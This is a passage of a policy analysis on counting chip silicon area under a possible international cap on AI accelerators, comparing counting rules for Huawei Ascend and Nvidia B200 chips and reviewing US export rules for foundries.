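The test for loose HBM appears to still be in force. The Bureau reprinted paragraph .c without change in February 2025, and a 2026 amendment to entry 3A090 in the Federal Register only moved a deadline in a note to paragraph .a. The DRAM limits probably still apply too, but the evidence is weaker. The January 2026 licensing rule amended the section that restricts supplies to advanced factories without changing the definition, though a later amendment to the definition is possible.

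### The memory in the Ascend 950PR

Any rule that counts HBM has to define it, and Huawei's 950PR shows how easily a designer can avoid a narrow definition. The 950PR has 128 GB of memory, the same as the 910C, but half the bandwidth, at 1.6 TB/s. Epoch AI thinks the memory is probably close to LPDDR, the low-power DRAM used in phones. In a purported image of the package, the memory modules are too far from the compute dies to be HBM. CXMT was also making LPDDR in large quantities in early 2026, when its HBM output was still small.

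Epoch AI also considers it possible that CXMT developed a custom type of memory for Huawei, somewhere between ordinary DRAM and HBM. The US test might not settle the matter either, because nobody has published the total area of the memory modules. At 1.6 TB/s, the memory would fall below 2 GB/s per square millimetre if the modules covered more than 800 mm².

Suppose a cap counted the layer area of HBM and no other memory, and leave aside I/O dies. One million square millimetres would allow 1,250 Ascend 950PRs but only 210 of the smaller 950DTs, although both have the same compute dies. Huawei would have a strong reason to use slower memory wherever customers could accept it.

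A limit on HBM alone would not affect Huawei's 950PRs. Based on Epoch AI's production estimates, these would supply about 43 per cent of the computing power and about 31 per cent of the memory bandwidth of Huawei's 2026 output. Epoch AI puts the total computing power at 880,000 H100-equivalents, a unit based on each accelerator's peak performance relative to that of Nvidia's H100.

Widening the definition to all DRAM in the package would cover the 950PR, but designers could then place the memory outside the package, and inspectors would have to count memory across whole servers. Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000 reaches 1.6 TB/s, the same bandwidth as the 950PR, with GDDR7, graphics memory that normally sits on the circuit board.

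### Limiting memory separately

Drafters who want to restrict memory could give it its own limit, which would avoid counting a square millimetre of DRAM the same as a square millimetre of logic. They would have to choose whether to limit the number of stacks, their capacity or their bandwidth.

A limit on the number of stacks would be the easiest to inspect, because the stacks are visible once the package is open. But stacks differ too much for a stack count to stay useful for long. The 950DT gets 4 TB/s from four stacks, while the 910C gets 3.2 TB/s from eight. A country that could buy or make newer HBM would get far more from the same number of stacks, just as a country with newer factories gets more from the same silicon area under an unweighted area cap.

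Capacity is also easy to check, since software can report it, and it covers every type of memory. But it is a poor guide to speed. The 910C and the 950PR have equal capacity, but one has twice the bandwidth of the other, and the two versions of the 950DT have equal bandwidth but differ in capacity by half. Capacity limits might also have little effect on the most powerful chips. Epoch AI cites reports that, because memory is scarce and expensive, Nvidia is considering as little as 192 GB for its coming Rubin Ultra instead of the 1 TB it first planned.

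Bandwidth is the closest measure of what memory contributes to performance, and a limit on it would apply to HBM, LPDDR and graphics memory alike. The Bureau's January 2026 licensing threshold is a precedent, since it covers DRAM inside and outside the package. However, inspectors could not verify bandwidth by measuring a chip's dimensions and would need to test each model in a laboratory. A maker could also ship its memory at a reduced speed and raise the speed later with an update.

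It is probably better to leave DRAM out of the area total and, if memory needs a limit, to cap total bandwidth. A country could still build accelerators with more memory per compute die than it does now, which would perform better on tasks such as decode, but it could not use memory to get around the limit on arithmetic.

### When a base die becomes logic

Excluding DRAM leaves open how to treat the base die, which contains transistors that process signals. Memory companies are also starting to have base dies made on logic processes. An HBM3E base die covers about 110 mm², so the B200's eight total 880 mm², more than half the area of its compute dies. Eight HBM4 base dies total about 1,090 mm².

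Nvidia plans to design its own base dies. According to Epoch AI, these would take over some of the memory-control circuitry that now sits on the compute die. Nvidia claims 30 per cent more bandwidth than HBM4E (the generation after HBM4), 15 per cent lower power consumption by the memory, and 25 per cent more area available on the compute die. Nvidia has not yet shipped the product, and Epoch AI reports these figures without having tested them. Epoch AI is also uncertain whether the Rubin Ultra, which it expects in 2028, will use such a base die.

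If the claim about area held in full and designers used all of the gain for arithmetic, an accelerator could offer up to 25 per cent more computing power with the same compute die area. Its counted area would not change under a cap that exempted base dies. I/O dies pose the same problem, but here the circuits move to a die underneath the memory, where a photograph of the package does not show it.

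US rules do not make clear whether an HBM base die counts toward applicable die area. Paragraph .c covers HBM permanently attached to "a logic integrated circuit designed as a control interface", so the Bureau of Industry and Security describes the base die as logic but classifies the whole stack as memory. Read literally, the definition of applicable die area would include a base die made on a FinFET process, but the Bureau's 2023 answer excluded all HBM area. Moving memory controllers into the base die would probably not change its classification, because they are a kind of control interface.

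Entry 3A090 lists in-memory processors, which calculate inside the memory device, among the chips it covers, so a stack with enough computing power of its own could reach the performance thresholds. Similarly, a cap that exempts memory should still count any stack that contains arithmetic units.

For functions other than arithmetic, a cap could count a base die once it takes over work that the compute die used to do. This fits the purpose of the rule, but inspectors would have to examine the circuits of both dies and agree on where each function belongs, and a memory controller could be split between the two. Counting the full area of the base dies would also be too harsh. If all eight in a package like the B200 were counted at once, they would add 880 mm², while a 25 per cent gain on 1,600 mm² of compute dies is worth at most 400 mm². Designers would therefore keep the memory controllers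 on the compute dies to avoid the larger count.

The manufacturing process is a more practical test. Base dies made on a DRAM process would stay exempt, because their transistors are slow and designers have little reason to move functions there. Base dies made on any logic process, planar or not, would count with a weight that depends on transistor density. Nvidia's Volta generation has roughly a fifth as many transistors per square millimetre as Blackwell. At that weight, 880 mm² of base dies would count as about 180 mm², or 11 per cent of the compute dies' area. Moving controllers off the compute die could still reduce the counted area, but by much less than under an exemption. A base die on a newer process would count for more.

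The process test has drawbacks too. It would count a standard base die made on a logic process even if the die did nothing new, which would raise the total for every accelerator with such memory. The die's maker could avoid the increase by going back to a DRAM process, but power consumption would probably rise. To identify the process, inspectors would need the memory company's records or would have to cut open a sample of each model.

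The distinction between base die and compute die may disappear. Epoch AI reports that the industry has long-term plans to put memory directly on top of logic. Huawei argues that this would let bandwidth grow as fast as computing power. Doubling a die's length and width quadruples its area and computing power but only doubles the length of its edges, where the memory connections are. Memory bonded to the face of the die could use the whole surface for connections.

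In such a device, the compute die would also serve as the base die. Counting footprint area would add nothing for the memory, however many layers it had. Counting layer area would add the full area of the compute die for each DRAM layer, so a 400 mm² compute die under eight layers of the same size would count as 3,600 mm². If the cap counted only layers made on a logic process, the device would count as 400 mm².

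## Five counting rules applied to the same chips

Compute dies, I/O dies, interposers and memory each raise their own arguments for and against counting. Once drafters have settled those arguments, they still have to turn the answers into one number per chip. A single formula can do this:

counted area = the sum, over all dies in the package, of weight × number of layers × die area

A die's area is its length times its width. The number of layers is one for a standalone die and nine for each HBM stack on the B200. The drafters choose the weight. A weight of one counts the silicon in full, zero leaves it out, and anything in between discounts it.

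The B200's memory, for example, adds 8 × 9 × 110 = 7,920 mm² at a weight of one and nothing at a weight of zero. If each stack counts as one layer, the memory adds 880 mm².

### The five rules

The table gives the weights for five rules that a drafter might plausibly choose.

| Rule | Compute dies | Non-planar I/O dies | Other planar logic dies | HBM | Interposers, bridges and blank dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
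| Compute-only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Non-planar | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Discount | 1 | 1 | Between 0 and 1, by transistor density | 0 | 0 |
| Footprint | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1, each stack as one layer | 1 for blank dies, 0 for silicon under other dies |
| Layer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1, every layer | 1 |

All the rules except the footprint rule count every layer of stacked logic. The non-planar rule is the US definition of applicable die area. It ignores a planar die even if the die does arithmetic, while the compute-only rule counts any die that does arithmetic. The discount rule counts planar logic but gives it less weight.

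The compute-only, non-planar and discount rules also leave out HBM base dies. Before HBM4, memory companies generally made base dies on DRAM processes, so these are not logic dies in the sense used here.

### Totals for three chips

For the Ascend 910C, the compute-only, non-planar and discount rules all give 2 × 665.61 = 1,331 mm². Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* also describes the 910C as having no separate I/O die, correcting the site's earlier view.

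The footprint rule adds eight memory stacks of 85 to 110 mm² each, which brings the 910C to between 2,011 and 2,211 mm². The layer rule counts nine dies in each stack, or 6,120 to 7,920 mm² of memory. It also counts the silicon interposers, assumed here to have the same total area as the parts they carry. The total is between 9,462 and 11,462 mm², assuming the 910C has silicon interposers, as Heim expects.

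The B200's compute dies total 1,600 to 1,716 mm², and its memory adds 880 mm² by footprint. TechInsights (2025) found that each stack has eight memory dies on top of a separate controller die, which is firmer evidence for the layer count than the capacity calculation alone. Under the layer rule, memory therefore adds 7,920 mm² instead of 880 mm². Nine silicon bridges of the size Intel used would add another 486 mm², for a total of 10,006 to 10,122 mm².

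The third example must be a chip with separate I/O dies. Nvidia's Rubin has them, but their areas are unpublished. Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin*, describe two of these dies, a smaller one that holds the links to the host processor and a larger one that holds 36 links to other GPUs.

A rumour allows a rough estimate of the area of Rubin's I/O dies. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's next-gen Rubin GPU, Vera CPU rumors* puts the B200's package at 3.3 reticle fields and Rubin's at 4, or about 3,430 mm². If Rubin's two reticle-size compute dies total 1,600 to 1,716 mm², like the B200's, subtracting them and the memory leaves about 630 to 740 mm² for I/O dies and gaps. The same subtraction for the B200, which has no I/O dies, leaves 235 to 350 mm² for gaps alone. Rubin's I/O dies might therefore cover about 275 to 510 mm², which would add 16 to 32 per cent to its compute die area, a range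 too wide for a comparison.

The 2019 Ascend 910 is a better example because Huawei published the area of every part except the interposer. Its compute die is 456 mm², and the I/O die brings the logic total to 624 mm². The footprint rule gives 1,228 mm², which Huawei presented as the chip's total.

The layer rule is less certain for this chip. TechInsights lists 32 GB of memory, or 8 GB for each of the four stacks. Each stack could have eight 1 GB DRAM dies or four 2 GB dies, which makes nine or five layers with the base die. At 96 mm² a layer, the memory adds 3,456 or 1,920 mm². The interposer adds at least 1,228 mm², and the total is about 5,500 or 4,000 mm².

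| Rule | Ascend 910 (2019) | Ascend 910C | B200 | B200 divided by 910C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute-only | 456 mm² | 1,331 mm² | 1,600–1,716 mm² | 1.20–1.29 |
| Non-planar | 624 mm² | 1,331 mm² | 1,600–1,716 mm² | 1.20–1.29 |
| Discount | 624 mm² | 1,331 mm² | 1,600–1,716 mm² | 1.20–1.29 |
| Footprint | 1,228 mm² | 2,011–2,211 mm² | 2,480–2,596 mm² | 1.12–1.29 |
| Layer | 4,000–5,500 mm² | 9,500–11,500 mm² | 10,000–10,100 mm² | 0.87–1.07 |

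The non-planar and discount rules give identical totals because none of the three chips appears to have a planar logic die. The I/O die of the 2019 chip is the least certain case, and if its process turned out to be planar, the non-planar rule would give 456 mm² instead of 624 mm².

Under the layer rule, the totals for all three chips are too high if the DRAM dies are smaller than the outline of the stack, and memory makes up nearly 80 per cent of the B200's total.

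### Which rules change the ranking

The B200 uses up more of the cap than the 910C under every rule except the layer rule. Under that rule, the B200's counted area could be anywhere from 13 per cent smaller to 7 per cent larger than the 910C's, so the available evidence isn't enough to rank them. The two chips have similar amounts of memory silicon, and the 910C's interposers add more area than the B200 gains from its larger compute dies.

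A country under a cap would care more about how much computing power it gets from its allowance. The next table shows each chip's peak 16-bit performance divided by its counted area, using 320 TFLOPS for the 2019 chip, 780 for the 910C and 2,500 for the fastest version of the B200.

| Rule | Ascend 910 (2019) | Ascend 910C | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute-only | 0.70 | 0.59 | 1.46–1.56 |
| Non-planar and discount | 0.51 | 0.59 | 1.46–1.56 |
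| Footprint | 0.26 | 0.35–0.39 | 0.96–1.01 |
| Layer | 0.06–0.08 | 0.07–0.08 | 0.25 |

On this measure Nvidia's B200 leads Huawei's 910C under every rule. Its lead is 2.5 to 2.7 times under the compute-only, non-planar and discount rules, and 2.5 to 2.9 times under the footprint rule. The lead is largest under the layer rule, at 3.0 to 3.7 times, mainly because that rule counts the 910C's interposers.

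The order of Huawei's 2019 chip and the 910C reverses depending on the counting rule, as it did for the 2019 chip and the 910B. The 2019 chip is ahead under the compute-only rule, the 910C is ahead under the non-planar, discount and footprint rules, and the layer rule cannot separate them.

Rescaling also changes how many chips a cap allows. A cap of one million square millimetres allows 751 Ascend 910Cs under the compute-only rule but only 87 to 105 under the layer rule. This would matter a great deal if negotiators agreed on the number first and left the counting rule to a technical annex, but it does no harm if the drafters choose the rule first.

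### A logic cap with a separate memory limit

Another rule could count only logic area and set a separate limit on total memory bandwidth. Each chip would then count toward both limits, and a country could build chips only until it reached one of them.

Suppose a treaty allows one million square millimetres of logic under the non-planar rule and 4,000 TB/s of memory bandwidth. A country that builds only 910Cs reaches the area limit first, at 751 chips, while the bandwidth limit would allow 1,250. A country that builds only B200s reaches the bandwidth limit first, at 500 chips, although the area limit would allow 582 to 625.

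The bandwidth limit matters for chips with more than 4 GB/s of bandwidth per square millimetre of logic, which is the ratio between the two limits here. The 910C has 2.4 GB/s per square millimetre and the B200 has 4.7 to 5.0. Excluding their I/O dies, Huawei's 950PR has about 2.0 and its 950DT about 5.0. Together, the two limits therefore distinguish the two versions of the Ascend 950, which the five rules cannot do unless they count memory.

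A memory limit would not necessarily reduce the number of chips. Nvidia could give each B200 6.4 TB/s of memory bandwidth instead of 8 and still build 625 of them with the same arithmetic units. Those chips would be slower at tasks that depend on memory, such as decode, but just as fast at prefill.

### The jump at the planar cutoff

The non-planar rule counts either all of a die's area or none of it, so a small change in the manufacturing process can determine whether the die counts at all. TSMC's 16 nm FinFET process kept the wiring dimensions of its planar 20 nm process, and the two pack circuits about equally tightly. But a 100 mm² I/O die would count as 100 mm² on the 16 nm process and as zero on the 20 nm one.

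Weights based on transistor density make the change more gradual. Nvidia's published figures for its products give a rough scale. The table shows the average density of five generations and the weight each process would receive. The two discount columns differ in their reference density, which is the density at which a die would count in full. The "sliding" column applies a density weight to every process, including the newest.

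| Process (Nvidia generation) | Million transistors per mm² | Non-planar rule | Discount, reference 100 | Discount, reference 26 | Sliding, reference 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 nm planar (Maxwell) | 13 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.5 | 0.13 |
| 12 nm FinFET (Volta) | 26 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 7 nm FinFET (Ampere) | 66 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.66 |
| 5 nm class (Hopper) | 98 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.98 |
| 5 nm class (Blackwell) | 121–130 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.21–1.30 |

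The discount rule leaves the jump in place if the drafters take a modern process as the reference. Moving from 28 nm to 12 nm then raises the weight from 0.13 to 1, nearly eight times, although the density only doubles. If they take the oldest non-planar process, at about 26 million transistors per square millimetre, the weight rises from 0.5 to 1 in proportion to the density, so the jump disappears and every non-planar die still counts in full.

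A sliding weight has no jump either, but drafters would have to agree on a density for every process, and density can be measured in several defensible ways. Epoch AI gives 224 million transistors per square millimetre for N3P, the TSMC process it lists for Rubin. According to Chu and colleagues, Rubin has 336 billion transistors and two reticle-size compute dies. Even if all the transistors were on those two dies, which total 1,600 to 1,716 mm², the average would be 196 to 210 million per square millimetre. The process figure is therefore at least 7 to 14 per cent higher than the product's actual density.

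A 10 per cent error in the density of a Chinese process changes Huawei's counted area by 10 per cent. Epoch AI puts SMIC's N+3 process at 113 million transistors per square millimetre and its successor, N+4, at 137 million. China could argue for lower figures based on finished products, and the United States for higher ones based on what the process can achieve.

The 910C adds another difficulty because its dies come from both TSMC and SMIC. If the two processes had different agreed densities, two 910Cs could use up different amounts of the cap.

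### A density weight on every die makes a transistor cap

If every logic die has a weight proportional to its transistor density, the cap no longer limits area. Let *d* be the density of a die's process and *D* the reference density, so that the weight is *d*/*D*. The formula becomes:

counted area = sum of (*d*/*D*) × layers × die area = (1/*D*) × sum of (*d* × layers × die area)

Density times area is the number of transistors on a die, so the sum on the right is the total number of transistors in the package. The counted area is that total divided by the reference density. At a reference density of 100 million transistors per square millimetre, a cap of one million square millimetres is a cap of 100 trillion transistors. The transistor total is the same quantity as the approximated transistor count that the Bureau of Industry and Security uses for chip factories.

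The B200 has 208 billion transistors, so its counted area becomes 2,080 mm² and the cap allows 480 of them. Huawei has not published a transistor count for the 910C. If its dies are as dense as Nvidia's Ampere, which TSMC also made on a 7 nm process, the 910C has about 87 billion transistors, so its counted area is about 870 mm² and the cap allows about 1,150 chips. If SMIC's process is less dense, as Tom's Hardware suspects, the cap would allow more.

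This changes the balance between the two chips more than any of the five rules does. The B200 uses 2.4 times as much of the cap as the 910C, compared with 1.2 to 1.3 times under the compute-only rule. Its lead in computing power per counted square millimetre falls from at least 2.5 times to about 1.35 times.

A transistor cap also does not loosen automatically when a factory moves to a denser process, but it still doesn't cap performance. By Chu and colleagues' figures, Rubin has 60 per cent more transistors than Blackwell and about 60 per cent higher performance at 16 bits. At 8 and 4 bits its performance is about 3.5 times as high, partly because Nvidia doubled the width of the arithmetic units only for the shorter formats. Developers who can use those formats would get more than twice as much computing power per transistor from Rubin as from Blackwell.

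### Wafer price and lithography steps as weights

A drafter could also base the discount on wafer price instead of transistor density, on the grounds that price reflects how scarce and advanced the production capacity is. Loh and Swaminathan show that a die of a fixed size costs more on each newer process, so a price scale would rank processes in roughly the same order as a density scale.

Unlike density, price can also compare logic with memory. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* estimates $900 for the two compute dies and $2,900 for the HBM, or about $0.56 per mm² of logic and $0.37 per mm² of memory layer. Each mm² of memory would therefore count as about 0.65 mm² of logic. The B200's 7,920 mm² of memory would count as about 5,200 mm², which is still more than three times its logic area.

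A price weight can change even when the silicon doesn't. Chu and colleagues report that ordinary DRAM has become much more expensive, while the price of HBM has moved less because buyers fixed it in long-term contracts. The weight would therefore depend on when each company signed its contracts. Contract prices are also confidential, and a state that owns or subsidises its factories can lower its own chip designers' counted area by setting them a low price.

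Counting lithography steps measures factory effort more directly. A factory builds a circuit in layers, and for each layer it projects a pattern onto the wafer one or more times. Machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light can print the finest patterns in a single exposure. Older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines need several exposures for the same patterns, a method called multipatterning.

A weight based on exposures would count Chinese silicon more heavily than a density weight does. Export controls keep SMIC from buying EUV machines. Epoch AI explains that SMIC could still make denser chips with DUV, but only with more complex multipatterning, which slows production and raises cost. SMIC's N+3 process has half the density of N3P, so a density weight would count N+3 silicon at half the value of N3P silicon. The exposure weight would probably be much higher, since each fine layer passes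 through the machines more often.

Whether counting exposures is fair depends on the purpose of the cap. It makes sense if drafters want to limit the use of scarce factory capacity. If they want to limit computing power, it would penalise the country with the weaker process twice, because its chips need more area and each square millimetre counts for more.

Factories could also reduce the number of exposures without making a simpler chip. In self-aligned patterning, the factory prints one coarse pattern, then adds and etches thin films to multiply its lines, which replaces some exposures with other steps. An inspector would see little of this on the finished die and would have to count the masks (the plates that carry the patterns) at the factory.

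| Basis | What it tracks | Likely weight of SMIC silicon relative to TSMC's newest | Main way to distort it | Where an inspector would check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor density | Amount of circuitry | About half | Understating the density | Design files, or a microscope examination of a sample |
| Wafer price | Market scarcity and cost | Uncertain, because SMIC's costs are high but the state can set prices | Subsidies and transfer prices | Confidential contracts |
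| Lithography steps | Use of scarce machines | Higher than by density | Replacing exposures with other steps | Masks and production records at the factory |

### How designers could respond

Designers would look for ways to get more chips out of the same cap. The table shows how many more chips a fixed cap would allow after each of three changes to an accelerator like the B200, with 1,600 mm² of compute dies and eight HBM stacks, assuming the designer changes nothing else.

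| Rule | Move 200 mm² of I/O to a planar die | Replace HBM with memory outside the package | Replace a silicon interposer with bridges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute-only | +14% | No change | No change |
| Non-planar | +14% | No change | No change |
| Discount | +6% to +12% | No change | No change |
| Footprint | –1% | +55% | No change |
| Layer | No change | About six times as many | +20% |

In the I/O column, the circuits take up 220 mm² on the planar die, because I/O circuits change little in size between processes. Under the non-planar rule, the counted area falls from 1,600 to 1,400 mm². Under the discount rule, the planar die adds 29 mm² at a weight of 0.13 or 110 mm² at a weight of 0.5. The discount rule recovers little of the lost area when the reference process is modern, because density weights are based on circuits growing on an older process, and I/O circuits hardly do. Counting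 the planar die at full weight would remove the incentive to move I/O circuits onto it.

The result is different for cache. If 100 mm² of cache took up six times the area on a 28 nm process, the planar die would count as 78 mm² at a weight of 0.13 and 300 mm² at a weight of 0.5. A designer would gain little at the lower weight and lose heavily at the higher one.

Moving cache back by one process generation is more realistic. Pal, Mallik and Gupta (2025) report in *System-Technology Co-Optimization for Advanced Integration* that SRAM has shrunk less than logic over recent generations. They cite a version of AMD's stacked-cache processor that has a 5 nm processor die and a cheaper 7 nm cache die. The non-planar and discount rules count both dies in full, so this move would not lower the counted area. A sliding weight would lower it. If 100 mm² of cache at a weight of 0.98 became 120 mm² at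 a weight of 0.66, its counted area would fall from 98 to 79 mm².

Moving the I/O to a new die does not lower the counted footprint if that die sits beside the compute dies. If the designer puts it underneath them, the counted footprint falls from 2,480 to 2,280 mm² and the cap allows 9 per cent more chips. Only the layer rule prevents both versions of the move from raising the number of chips allowed.

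The layer rule does worst when memory sits outside the package. Without HBM, the chip's counted area falls from about 10,000 mm² to about 1,650 mm². Nvidia has already designed an accelerator of this kind, the Rubin CPX, for prefill. SemiAnalysis describes it as a single die in a conventional package, with 128 GB of GDDR7 graphics memory that costs less than half as much per gigabyte as HBM. But it reads that memory at only about 2 TB/s, compared with 20.5 TB/s for the standard Rubin.

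Commercial conditions can outweigh that saving. Chu and colleagues report that as DRAM became more expensive, Nvidia began exploring prefill versions with HBM after all. But a sixfold larger allowance would be a much stronger incentive than a difference in memory prices, so a layer cap would probably push designers back towards memory outside the package wherever customers could accept it. A separate limit on total bandwidth would not reward the switch, because it covers every type of memory.

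Replacing the interposer reduces the counted area only under the layer rule, from 12,000 to about 10,000 mm². The same change would give Huawei 18 to 19 per cent more 910Cs. The interposer doesn't count under the footprint rule because it lies beneath other dies, or under the compute-only, non-planar and discount rules because it has no logic. Chip designers have reasons to replace the interposer even without a cap. According to SemiAnalysis, Nvidia switched to bridges for Blackwell because large silicon interposers are hard to handle and lower the yield.

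A rule that leaves out all passive silicon can miss dies that raise performance. Pal and colleagues describe how Graphcore, a British chip company, bonded a die of capacitors to its compute die and got about 40 per cent higher performance. The layer rule would count the capacitor die. The compute-only, non-planar and discount rules would count none of it, although it adds more performance than moving I/O off the compute die does.

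### What each rule costs to inspect

The footprint rule is the easiest to check. An inspector has to open the package and photograph it, but doesn't have to cut a die, identify a manufacturing process or ask the maker what a part does.

Applying the compute-only rule requires the same photograph and an agreement on which dies count as compute dies. The dies are easy to classify in the 910C and the B200. For a package with several kinds of logic die, an inspector would have to examine the circuits of each new design to check that an exempt die contains no arithmetic units.

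Under the non-planar rule, an inspector has to cut open one sample of each die design to see the shape of its transistors and count the layers of logic, but doesn't need to know what the die does. The discount rule requires the same inspection, plus an agreed density for each planar process. Few designs would need that density at present, because most known I/O dies are non-planar.

To apply a sliding weight, inspectors need each die's density and proof of which factory made it. One sample would not be enough for a chip like the 910C, since one unit might contain TSMC dies and the next SMIC dies. Inspectors would need factory records that trace individual dies, or a way to tell the two versions apart after opening the package.

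The layer rule would take the most work to verify, because inspectors would have to count the layers inside memory stacks as well. A maker can buy stacks for the same accelerator from several suppliers, and their layer counts can differ. Inspectors would therefore need more than one sample of each design. They would have to cut open stacks from each supplier and check again whenever a supplier changed its product.

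A bandwidth limit alongside a logic cap would replace this cutting with a laboratory test of each model.

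## When in production a die is assigned to an accelerator

All five counting rules start from a finished package, but a die is not yet part of a package when it leaves the factory (fab). AMD has put the same eight-core die into desktop and server processors. An I/O die, a memory stack or an interposer could also end up in an accelerator, in another product or in a warehouse. A cap therefore has to specify when a die counts and toward which country's total.

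### Five places to count

The silicon for an accelerator comes from logic fabs, memory fabs and interposer lines. A packaging plant joins the parts, and a data centre installs the finished accelerator. Inspectors could count the silicon at any of these places.

| Place | What inspectors can measure | What is still unknown | How they could count a die twice | How they could miss one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
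| Logic fab | Wafers, die size, process | Yield, and often the final product | The packaging plant reports the same die again | A foreign fab made it |
| Memory fab | DRAM wafers, vias in each die | Who will use the stack | The stack's buyer reports the same layers again | The stack is an import |
| Interposer line | Outline and wiring pattern | Whether the maker will use it | Two interposers in one package look like two accelerators | The interposer contains no silicon |
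| Packaging plant | Dies received, packages finished, opened samples | Whether failed packages hold usable dies | Another plant repackages the die | The die stays in storage, or the plant is secret |
| Installed system | Accelerators in racks, measured performance | What the owner keeps elsewhere | The accelerator moves between two inspections | It is a spare, or the site is too small to inspect |

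The number of wafers a logic fab processes sets only an upper limit on the number of accelerators it can supply. A 300 mm wafer has room for roughly 80 dies the size of those in the Ascend 910C, so 10,000 wafers hold about 800,000. If half of them work, the fab can supply 200,000 910Cs, at two dies each. If 30 per cent work, it can supply 120,000. Fabs treat yield as a trade secret, and partly defective dies may still go into slower models.

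The destination of memory dies is easier to infer, because inspectors could recognise HBM dies by their many vias before they are stacked. But makers of network processors and programmable chips also buy HBM, so a stack may not go into an accelerator.

Interposers are even easier to match with a product, because their contacts must line up with the dies above. Even if passive interposers don't count toward the cap, the number made for a given design would help check how many packages the maker plans to build. This check would be weaker for designs with small silicon bridges, because a maker might use the same bridge in several products.

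The number of compute dies in each accelerator is first settled at the packaging plant, where some packages fail. If one in five fails, as Epoch AI assumes, Huawei has to start 1,250 packages to finish 1,000 Ascend 910Cs. The 1,250 packages use 1.66 million mm² of compute dies, but the 1,000 finished ones contain only 1.33 million. A cap that counted only finished packages would let a maker declare good packages defective and keep them. If the cap counted every package started, it would be stricter for countries with less reliable packaging, much as counting disabled cores is stricter for fabs with low yields.

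An accelerator's status can change after installation. The National Law Review explains that under the November 2026 US rule, chips already in a foreign data centre can come under a new licence requirement if the operator starts renting enough of their computing power to Chinese companies. Holland & Knight add that separate sites count together if they are networked to work as a single pool, so operators can't avoid the limit by spreading chips across sites. An area cap that counted installed accelerators would need similar rules for sites that share work.

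### Which country the die counts against

The production chain also crosses borders. If a Taiwanese fab makes a die, a Malaysian plant packages it and an American company installs it, three governments could each report the same silicon, or each could leave the reporting to the others.

Huawei's supply from TSMC shows how large the gap can be. The US House Select Committee on China (2026) wrote to the Bureau of Industry and Security that Huawei had obtained millions of Ascend dies from TSMC in 2023 and 2024 through Sophgo, a Chinese design firm that ordered about $500 million of wafers as if the products were its own. At SemiAnalysis' estimate of 2.9 million dies, this was about 1.9 billion mm² of compute silicon. A cap on the output of Chinese fabs would have missed all of it, and a cap on Taiwan's output would have counted it against Taiwan instead of China.

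If the cap is meant to limit how much computing hardware each country has, a die should count against the country that ends up with it. The fab's records then serve to check the importing country's figures.

### Who vouches for a die under US rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security faced the same problem when it wrote its January 2025 rule for foundries, which make chips that other companies design. It worried that a customer could order a die just below the old warning level of 50 billion transistors and have another company package it into a controlled chip that the foundry never saw.

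The Bureau's solution was to reverse the burden of proof by presuming that advanced logic dies are controlled data-centre chips. The 2025 rule offered three ways to overcome this presumption:

- The designer is on the Bureau's approved list, which began with 33 companies, or is "authorized". Authorized designers have their headquarters in Taiwan or certain other countries, mostly US allies, and give the foundry information that it passes on to the Bureau.
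- The foundry packages the die itself, outside Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo (which include China), and attests that the finished package is below the transistor limit.
- One of 24 approved packaging firms makes the same attestation.

The limit is 30 billion transistors, but for packages without HBM it rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. If a die counts as 17 billion transistors, a package with one is below the limit, but a package with two has 34 billion. In 2027 the two-die package would be over the limit only if it had HBM. The dies are identical when they leave the fab, so the foundry can't know which limit applies until someone decides how to package them.

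The Bureau placed the reporting duty on foundries because only a few can make such chips, while there are far more designers and packaging firms. Every quarter, foundries must report each authorized designer's controlled chips by product name, model number where known, and quantity. These reports are close to the production record a cap would need. But foundries don't have to report chips for approved designers, which include Nvidia and AMD, so the reports leave out most of the world's accelerators.

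Attestation also depends on trusting the packaging plant. The Bureau keeps companies headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country off its approved lists because their governments could press them to give foundries false information. A US–China cap that relied on attestations would need them from the plants that package Huawei's accelerators, which the US rule excludes. So inspectors would have to be present at those plants or check their output independently.

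### The foundry rule after November 2026

The foundry rule is still in force and is now stricter. Its status was uncertain for a time because the licence requirement behind it had first appeared in the AI Diffusion Rule, a separate regulation from the last days of the Biden administration. The Bureau announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. In August 2026, the House Select Committee on China warned that foundries might conclude they could export unpackaged dies without the checks. It suggested that the Bureau either clarify the requirement or repeal the Diffusion Rule and create a separate rule for foundries.

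On 19 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security published a rule that formally ended the Diffusion Rule (*Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls*). According to the National Law Review, foundries and packaging firms now need a licence to ship a data-centre chip covered by paragraph 3A090.a to any country if the chip's designer is neither approved nor authorized.

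The new rule also removes the two attestation routes for designers that are located, or have their ultimate parent, in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil or the countries that the United States already restricts on grounds of national security, missile technology or arms embargoes. These designers generally have to be approved or authorized themselves, even if a trusted plant is willing to attest that the package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. Holland & Knight note that Israeli designers can't qualify as authorized because Israel is outside the eligible country groups.

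Authorized status is also temporary. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the deadline for designers to apply for full approval from 13 April to 31 December 2026. Unless the November rule changed that deadline, a designer that applies will then remain authorized for only 180 days.

The stricter presumption seems to be affecting ordinary chips. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* cites a Nikkei Asia report that TSMC held back several shipments, to Chinese and other designers, while it checked them for compliance. An unnamed source told Nikkei that the rule covered processors for smartphones and cars as well as data-centre chips. The article presents the presumption for 16 nm and 14 nm chips as new, but it dates from January 2025, and the November change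 was to how companies can overcome it.

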